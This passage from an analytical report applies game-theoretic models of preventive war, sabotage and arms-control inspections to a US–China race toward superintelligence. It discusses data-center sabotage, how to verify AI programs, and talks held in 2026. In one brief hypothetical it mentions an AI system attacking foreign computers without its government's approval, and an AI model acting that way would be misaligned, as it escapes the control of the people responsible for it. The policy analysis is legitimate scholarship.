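Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not end a rival's program, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over activity that looks harmless. But they compare the danger to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. They think the risk would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Secret cyberattacks might then leave both sides expecting to win, because one would not know how badly the other had compromised its systems.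 Private information of this kind is the other path to war in Fearon's 1995 article.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The competing theories differ most about what rivals will do once AI begins to do most AI research by itself. If MAIM is correct, rivals should then issue warnings, probably in private, and the leading state should slow down or accept inspections. If the leader ignores the warnings and no rival attacks, the threat was never credible. If a rival attacks and the leader keeps building, the threat was credible but too weak to deter.

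The kind of interference also matters, because a country that plans to copy its rival has reason to steal models and leave the computers running, while one that fears domination has reason to damage the computers. Theft alone would not prove that China is content to follow, since spying is also the first step toward sabotage. Years of theft without damage, even as American AI pulled further ahead, would be better evidence.

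Fearon expects states that fear AI to make their own nuclear weapons harder to find and destroy, much as Russia developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly in response to American missile defenses. If China invested heavily in this kind of protection and showed little interest in disabling data centers, that would support his view. The evidence would not be conclusive, though, because China has other reasons to expand its arsenal.

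Records of what Chinese leaders expect from AI would be more useful than any of these signs. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If that skepticism faded and Beijing still made no threats, Beijing's restraint would be much harder to explain as a failure to see the danger.

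## Where AI investment differs from a nuclear weapons program

Most of these arguments about sabotage rely on models of nuclear weapons programs, and the comparison is also common well outside game theory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover how scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. Others cover international institutions, domestic safety rules, or rivalry between states.

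Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one narrow use, while AI is useful across the whole economy. They add that private companies develop most AI, that software is hard to monitor, that the technology changes quickly, and that governments do not share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons' dangers after Hiroshima. Most of these objections correspond to a specific part of the models.

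| Part of the model | First nuclear weapon | AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of investing, k | The state pays and earns little back | Customers repay part or all of it |
| Investor | A government, usually weaker than its rival | Private companies, many of them in the leading state |
| Size of the shift, Δ | One jump, which a test can confirm | Many small gains, with possible jumps in single abilities |
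| Effectiveness of a strike, N | Years, if the strike destroys a key plant | Perhaps years for data centers, but months for knowledge |
| What D can offer T | Money, fuel, an end to sanctions | Little that would match the growth AI might bring |

The cost of war, C, is also higher if the target already has nuclear weapons.

### An investment that earns money

In Debs and Monteiro's model, T invests only to gain power. Suppose an investment that escapes attack also earns b from customers. (This extension is illustrative, not a published result.) If D attacks every investment it sees, T's expected gain is now (1 − p_s)(δΔ + b), so the threat keeps the peace only if

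p_s ≥ 1 − k/(δΔ + b).

With k at 0.05, a b of 0.2 raises the threshold from 86 to 91 percent.

Revenue also makes an investment harder to interpret. When b is larger than k, T would build even if it expected no gain in power, so D can see a data center clearly and still not know whether it is a threat. D could therefore start a war after correctly detecting an investment but misjudging its effect on power, a mistake that Debs and Monteiro's model does not allow.

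A low net cost also makes a program harder to prevent with a deal. In the earlier example of a small shift, a deal could hold only if the program cost T at least about 0.13, so a deal could prevent a program that cost 0.20. If customers repaid half of that, the net cost would be 0.10 and the deal would fail, because T would demand at least 0.284 of the disputed good in each period and D could credibly promise no more than 0.281.

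If a data center's revenue exceeds its full cost, the two states have nothing to gain from a deal in which D compensates T for not building it. Spaniel's agreements work because weapons use up resources that the states could share, but a profitable data center adds to those resources. T would want compensation for its lost profit as well as its lost power, which is more than D would lose by letting T build. The two states could still gain from a deal that prevented a war or a catastrophe.

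All of this depends on customers paying for AI. If AI companies earn much less than they expect, the net cost of building it will rise, and their projects will become easier to deter and buy off.

### Companies in the leading state

In the nuclear cases, the United States or Israel usually worried about a weaker country. With AI, the strongest country is also one of the largest investors. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarizes Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. The weaker state may therefore have the most reason to fear a shift in power.

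Swapping the two states' positions does not by itself change the strike condition. Suppose T starts with a war payoff of 0.6 and D with 0.2, so that C is still 0.2. D would still fight to stop a shift larger than 0.22. But T can gain at most another 0.4, and a weaker D is less likely to succeed in stopping the program. If its attack had an even chance of working, D would attack only to stop a shift larger than 0.44. That is more than T can gain, so D would accept anything T could build. In Debs and Monteiro's model, an attack always stops the investment, so this possibility does not arise.

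A leading state that wants to reassure its rivals also faces the commitment problem, since it has to make its promise of restraint credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could promise not to use AI to trample its adversaries, even if it became able to. The paper concludes that a credible promise would be difficult if adversaries were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. It considers reassurance more feasible if adversaries are unsure, which it finds the more realistic case. This fits the strike condition. A D that expects a shift of 0.25 is only just willing to fight, so modest reassurance could be enough to dissuade it.

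The models also treat T as one decision-maker that weighs national power against cost. A company weighs its own revenue against its own costs and may ignore the effect on national power. If b is 0.2 and k is 0.05, a company that cares only about money would stop building once the chance of an attack reached 75 percent, while a state that also valued national power would continue until the chance reached 91 percent.

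Companies might therefore be easier to deter than governments, if they believe the threat and bear the loss. But if the government promised to repay 80 percent of what a company lost in an attack, the company would keep building until the chance of an attack reached 94 percent. The company would also have little reason to consider what a wider war would do to the rest of the country.

Any deal between states therefore requires governments that can control their companies. One proposal in Hatz's review, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace," takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program. States that joined would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. Without domestic regulation, a government could promise a rival restraint while one of its companies kept building frontier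 AI.

### Progress without a finishing point

In Bas and Coe's model, D can learn from a test explosion that T has built a nuclear weapon, but AI has no equivalent test. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that measurements of its abilities are often inaccurate. Experts do not even agree on whether anyone has built AGI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

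The best available measures show steady progress in AI. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If power rose in the same way, no particular month would be the obvious time to attack.

Individual scores are much less certain than that trend. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158, with a confidence interval of about 155 to 166. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about nine months of progress. A government could follow the published tests closely and still be badly wrong about how advanced its rival's AI is.

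A steady average can also hide a sudden gain in a single ability. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier model that anyone could download. But in 41 attempts it never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code. The strongest American models reached it in about 20 of 41 attempts on average.

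The testers called these results preliminary, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Even so, the test shows that a model can be partly competent at a task but fail at the part that matters most in a conflict. Military power could therefore jump even while the index rose smoothly, so a rival would learn more from measuring a few dangerous abilities than from the general score.

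It is unclear whether the lack of a finishing point makes an attack more likely. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language summary of one of its papers, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is.

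D has a reason to wait with AI that it lacks with nuclear weapons. Once T has a bomb, it can use it to retaliate, so D has to attack before T finishes. A trained AI system still needs chips and electricity to run, so D could wait to see what the system can do and attack the data centers later, unless T had by then used the system to protect them or to disarm D. The models assume that T keeps a completed capability forever, which may make D's choice seem more urgent than it is with AI.

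### How long an attack would set a program back

An attack can destroy a data center but is much less likely to destroy what the developers have learned. They can keep copies of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) in many places. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once developers release the weights or the know-how gets out. A competitor can also use distillation, training its own model on another model's outputs.

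Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, according to an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that Hatz describes. Ord argued that AI laboratories with equally strict security would also leak their key ideas. Even with stolen secrets, the Soviet Union had to build plants to make material for a bomb, whereas a country that steals a model's weights skips the training run and needs only enough chips to use the model.

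The time others take to catch up roughly indicates how long knowledge stays exclusive. CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months.

| Source of the estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
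| Epoch AI | Downloadable and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | The same | About 2 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, according to Caixin Global | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7 percent in performance |

CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. Developers cannot easily prepare a model for questions they have not seen. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's long-run average.

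Converting a gap in ability into months is also difficult. Epoch AI finds that downloadable models trail closed ones by four months on average, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as much, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

If an attack somehow destroyed every copy of T's best model, T could start again from a downloadable one that was less than a year behind. Replacing the hardware would probably take longer. Abilene took about two and a half years from the first clearing of land to the opening of the last buildings. T could shorten the delay by moving its work to other data centers, including commercial ones, so a strike's effectiveness depends on how much of T's computing power survives.

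The less time a strike delays T, the larger the shift must be to justify the strike. In Debs and Monteiro's repeated game, with the same six-month periods as in the Iranian example and a cost of war of 0.5, D needs a shift larger than about 0.14 if a strike delays T by two years, and larger than 0.29 if it delays T by six months.

The spread of knowledge also limits what D loses by waiting. If T gained the baseline shift of 0.4 and kept it forever, D's loss would have a present value of 3.6. If D caught up after six months and T made no further progress, the loss would be 0.36. But T would probably keep advancing. Since 2023, Chinese developers have repeatedly matched older American models while American developers released better ones, so D would more likely face a continuing lead of several months than a temporary one.

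How much that lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could plausibly bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the ordinary pace, and D might not have time to copy the leader before the leader used its advantage. Skeptics answer that new ideas would still have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow their effect on power.

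### What a rival could offer in return

The United States paid for North Korea's restraint partly with fuel oil, which replaced some of the energy that North Korea gave up. A country that gave up frontier AI might lose much more. Suppose, for illustration, that its economy would grow by 3 percent a year with AI and 2 percent without it. After ten years it would be losing about 10 percent of its annual output, and after 20 years about 22 percent. A fixed payment would not be enough to cover this growing loss. D would have to promise payments that grew every year, and it would be more tempted to stop paying as they grew.

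Access to AI would be a better substitute for a state's own AI program than money. Hatz's review includes a proposal called "NPT+," which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, combined with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. A leading state could let a weaker one use its models if the weaker state agreed not to build its own. The weaker state would get much of the economic growth from AI, but it would depend on the leader to keep the service running. It would have reason to worry about that, since Qaddafi was overthrown with NATO's help after he gave up his nuclear weapons program.

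This arrangement is of little use to a deterrer that is behind in AI. China could not persuade the United States to restrain its program by offering AI services that American companies already provide. It could instead offer to restrain its own program at the same time, or make a concession in another dispute.

A leader's offer to share may also look like an attempt to stay ahead. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and others, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it for that reason. On their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further.

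Economic growth could instead reduce the need for a bargain. In the models, states divide a good of fixed size, but AI might make the good larger. In the two-period example, D would keep 40 percent of the good if T built and 80 percent if D attacked. If T's investment also enlarged the good by more than about 44 percent in the second period, D would do better by letting T build than by attacking, despite the smaller share.

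That calculation is another illustrative extension. It applies to income and trade but not to territory such as Taiwan, and it assumes that D would actually get its share. Rendall and colleagues also raise the possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments, which would remove the main cause of preventive war in Fearon's theory. But the states would first have to get through the period before AGI, when the fear of a coming shift might already be strong.

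### What remains of the comparison

AI is most like a nuclear program in its physical infrastructure. Training a frontier model requires large data centers, which take months or years to build, and advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers. AI therefore has the delay between investing and gaining power that Debs and Monteiro's model depends on.

Several works in Hatz's review treat chips as the closest equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium. Girish Sastry and others argue that governments can control computing hardware because it is tangible and its supply chain is concentrated, neither of which is true of data or algorithms. They also recognize that the comparison is limited, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because nuclear weapons have no equivalent of publishing a trained model's weights. Mauricio Baker, also in the review, thinks inspectors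 could make AI agreements no harder to verify than the nuclear weapons agreements they have already handled, if they concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

Control over supplies also favors the leading side. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips. China's limits on rare earths give it some influence, but it has no equally strong control over American chip supplies. A weak deterrer may therefore have fewer peaceful ways to slow a strong target than the United States had in the nuclear cases.

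Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons even where the two technologies differ. Researchers use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. None of these uses requires AI to behave like a nuclear weapon, and the differences can themselves lead to useful findings, such as that nuclear inspections would not work for software.

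This is a good defense of borrowing the strike condition, which concerns power and the cost of war and would apply to any technology. It is weaker for predictions, because a model's forecast can fail when one of its assumptions does. We also have only one nuclear age to learn from, and its history can make a race seem as reasonable as an agreement to prevent one. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

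## Whether monitoring AI investment prevents attack or invites it

Plans for AI agreements often include inspections like those used for nuclear programs. The models of hidden investment seem to support inspections, since D has no reason to attack on suspicion if it can see what T is building. But an inspector who confirms that a site is harmless may also learn how to destroy it.

### Inspections that help an attacker

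Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this danger. They ask why rivals so rarely agree to stop arming when, as in Spaniel's theory, both would gain by saving the cost. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access, unless something makes the access itself dangerous.

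In their model, D either starts a conflict or offers T a share of the good in each period. T decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to invest. An investment costs k and produces the new capability with probability λ. If the investment doesn't succeed at once, D sees it with probability p_s, which is higher when T is open. Openness may also improve D's prospects in a conflict. The conflict could be an invasion, a limited strike or an arms race.

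A deal has to meet two requirements, given below for the simple case where openness helps D in a conflict without changing T's payoff from it. Capital W and V are totals over all periods.

Transparency: δ[λ + p_s(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W_T(1) − V_T) − k

Security: 1 + δW_D(open) + δ[λW_T(1) + (1 − λ)V_T] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_T(1) is T's payoff from conflict once it has the capability, and V_T is what it gets if the deal collapses. S is the surplus, or how much more the two states have with the deal than without it. The left side of the transparency requirement is what D can take away, multiplied by the chance that D detects cheating, and the right side is T's gain from cheating.

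The security requirement is the sum of what D could get by attacking an open T and what T could get by shutting the inspectors out and investing. If that sum exceeds the total value of the good, no division can keep both states in the deal.

The table applies these conditions to the baseline example, in which investment costs 0.05 and has a 25 percent chance of success in each period, and war destroys part of the good in every period. Without a deal, D would attack at once.

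| D's war payoff per period when T is open | Detection needed for a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (openness exposes nothing) | 30% |
| 0.65 | 51% |
| 0.70 | 93% |
| 0.71 or more | No level is enough |

The figure starts low because T usually needs several attempts, and each one gives D another chance to catch it. It rises steeply because when D expects more from war, it offers T less to keep the peace, which makes cheating more attractive. Small leaks of military information can therefore ruin a deal that looked easy to verify.

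If openness exposed nothing D could exploit, a deal would always be possible, however quickly T could build. With perfect monitoring, D would learn of any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by trying one. Debs and Monteiro's finding that hidden investment leads to war still holds, but T now chooses to hide its investment because D cannot promise not to exploit what inspectors find. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the main results to two states that can both arm, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

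### Palaces, dockyards and missile plants

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's leading case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him.

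The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern, and officials in Washington read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

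Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no support for the common view that Saddam kept his weapons ambiguous to deter Iran. They also reject Debs and Monteiro's claim that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no program. They argue that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that American investigators managed something similar at modest cost after the invasion. That is true, but the regime had already fallen by then, so the investigators could not endanger it.

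The conclusion that the war would not have happened without this trade-off is too strong. A government that was already trying to overthrow Saddam might have attacked him even if he had proved he was disarmed. There is much stronger evidence about why he refused full access than about what would have happened if he had granted it.

The Washington Naval Treaty avoided the problem by including no inspections. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, since a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain opposed such inspections partly because it did not want other countries to know that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

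In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them in its own plants. The two sides settled on inspections at fewer sites. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The 2015 deal with Iran also kept inspectors away from some secrets. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

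### The dead zone

The right sensor may not exist for every technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and used two properties to explain the prospects for controlling them. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look harder when distinguishability is low, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

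| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to control | Warships and aircraft: control with limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: control with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, checking compliance requires inspections so close that they reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in this zone.

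A chapter of the 2025 RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in the dead zone. The same algorithm can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of drones, and the chapter predicts that developers could retrain a civilian system for war in hours. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces, but an inspector checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

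This argument is strongest for trained models. A large data center is easy to recognize, even if its purpose is not, so states could limit buildings instead of software. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option that the great powers had between the world wars. They could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and checked the ban without inspectors, but they would have lost the vehicles' economic benefits. A cap on all large data centers would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on certain kinds of training, but states would lose the economic benefits of the data centers it ruled out.

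Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel," a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware and isolated networks, and require that humans be able to follow the systems' reasoning. Members would share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules. The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and put stricter conditions on exports to outsiders.

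Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments buy a great deal of AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the group. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost it $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel could work only if secret leads are short, cheating brings a limited advantage, and the first state to build AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. D would have little reason to attack under those conditions anyway. The cartel could reduce suspicion in an ordinary arms competition, but it offers no protection if a rival expects a decisive advantage. It also marks only the systems that a state admits are military, so a state could keep a powerful civilian model unmarked until it needed to convert it for military use.

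### When partial monitoring is worse than none

The two-period example can illustrate both effects of monitoring together, though this arithmetic is not a published result. Suppose war would cost 0.5 and D detects half of all investments. As in the earlier case of a nuclear-armed T, D would rather let T build than fight.

Now suppose that T admits inspectors, who raise the detection probability to 0.8. They also learn enough about T's sites to make an attack much more effective, which lowers the cost of war to 0.2. D is now willing to fight, but the detection probability is still below the 0.86 needed to deter T from investing. The chance of war rises from zero to 78 percent.

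| Monitoring | p_s | Cost of war, C | Chance that T invests | Chance of war | T's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Partial, exposes little | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Partial, exposes much | 0.8 | 0.2 | 86% | 78% | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Nearly complete, exposes much | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.52 |

In the last row, monitoring deters both the investment and the war. But T is still 0.31 worse off than it was without inspectors, and would want D to compensate it. D could do so and still gain, because its own total has risen by 0.36. Once T's sites are exposed, however, D gets 1.52 if it doesn't pay and 1.21 if it does. Even attacking would give it 1.32. T therefore has good reason to refuse the inspectors, although a deal that both states kept would benefit both.

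Inspections are unlikely to make open war between nuclear powers this much less damaging to the attacker, because knowing a data center's layout gives no protection from retaliation. Sabotage is the more realistic danger. If inspectors learned which building mattered most and how to disable its power or cooling, a saboteur's chance of success might rise from 10 to 50 percent, which would make an attempt five times as valuable to D. Mueller similarly warns in the RAND collection that transparency may calm a rival's suspicions but also tends to increase its ability to attack.

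### What outsiders can see of an AI buildout

Rivals can see much of an AI buildout without inspectors. They can follow construction by satellite, as they could at the Stargate sites, and they can estimate a data center's future electricity use from permits and power plants. Company statements provide some of the remaining information.

Governments that license chip exports can also track some purchases. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But chip ownership is an unreliable measure of use, because customers can rent computing power in another country. The Commerce Department tightened its rules that month partly to restrict Chinese access to overseas data centers.

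Outsiders see much less of what happens on the chips. Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter that meaningful progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, which rivals cannot easily assess. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a military system, and the building looks the same either way. Companies usually publicize their breakthroughs, and Vaynman and Volpe expect them to keep doing so, but add that a visible commercial business could help hide military work.

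D may therefore detect nearly all investment in capacity but rarely detect a decision to use that capacity for military power. Iran's enrichment program left its rivals in a similar position. States could verify limits on the number or size of data centers mostly by satellite, as they relied on spies to verify the naval treaties. Verifying limits on what a state may train would require access to the machines, which poses the greatest security risk.

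Kreps suggests checking AI development without intrusive inspections by tracking computing power, auditing open hardware designs, and measuring patterns of energy use. Vaynman and Volpe would add regular audits of military AI systems and checks that the required watermarks still work. Neither chapter reports testing any of these methods. Vaynman and Volpe call their ideas preliminary and leave the detailed rules to a later study.

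Weak methods could still be enough in combination. Three independent methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5 percent, just over the 86 percent that the two-period example requires. But the methods would probably not be independent. A training run as small as DeepSeek's for V3 might escape all three, especially on rented chips.

### Whether a visible lead is safer

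Kreps assumes a moderate level of openness, in which governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of training while designs and data stay secret. She does not want states to open their laboratories to one another. Sharing only test results and scale largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, because this information reveals little about how to attack a site.

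Her argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tends to assume the worst and may strike before it falls further behind. She attributes the American and Soviet crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to this uncertainty. She therefore favors faster and more visible progress. Once AGI arrived, it might also help if governments used it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade and their forecasts began to agree.

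Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival stays secretive, and that governments could make a crisis worse by trusting a flawed simulation. Her historical evidence is also mixed, since the Cuban missile crisis began after American aerial photographs had removed most of the doubt about what the Soviet Union was building.

Openness can calm a rival or alarm it, depending on what the rival already believes. In the earlier example, D expected AI to shift power by either 0.8 or 0.1, and it would start a war that cost 0.5 only if it was at least about 65 percent sure of the larger shift. Suppose T has begun an investment it cannot stop, and the two shifts are equally likely. D does not attack if it knows only those odds, but it does if T's test results show that the shift will be 0.8. Openness therefore raises the chance of war from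 zero to one half.

If D instead began 70 percent sure of the larger shift, it would attack without further evidence. Openness would then prevent war in the 30 percent of cases where D was wrong. Kreps is therefore right about rivals who already think the larger shift is likely. Her advice is riskier with a government that doubts AI's importance, as Delaney thinks many influential people in China do.

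The effect of openness also depends on timing. It can deter T from starting a planned investment, but D may attack if it learns of the investment only after T has committed itself. Openness about an AI program is therefore safest before the decisive spending, although there is the least to show at that stage.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to inspect each other's programs. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in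 general.

Bessent described the plans in a November speech, reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The channel could help if an accident at a data center looked like sabotage, or if an AI system attacked foreign computers without its government's approval. It would not reveal to either government how far the other's secret programs had advanced.

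Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

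*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Verifying it would be difficult because a weapon that waits for human approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which puts this promise in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

The competition continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times reported that new American chip restrictions came three days before the summit. Bessent said the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Remarks like these encourage a rival to expect a large shift in power, which Mueller had advised the leading state to avoid.

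### Evaluators inside the companies

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor could avoid the trade-off. It would get all the access it needed but report only whether the state was keeping its promise. Both sides would have to trust it to reveal any cheating and to keep everything else secret, including from spies among its own staff.

Two leading American companies have promised something that partly resembles such monitoring. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators with enough access could examine unreleased models, which cannot be observed by satellite.

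The evaluators' findings could reassure China only if Beijing believed them. The promises come from two private companies in one country and don't limit what the American government does with AI. Chinese leaders would have more reason to trust evaluators they had helped choose, but the United States would then have to worry that some of those evaluators were spies, as Saddam did about the inspectors in Iraq.
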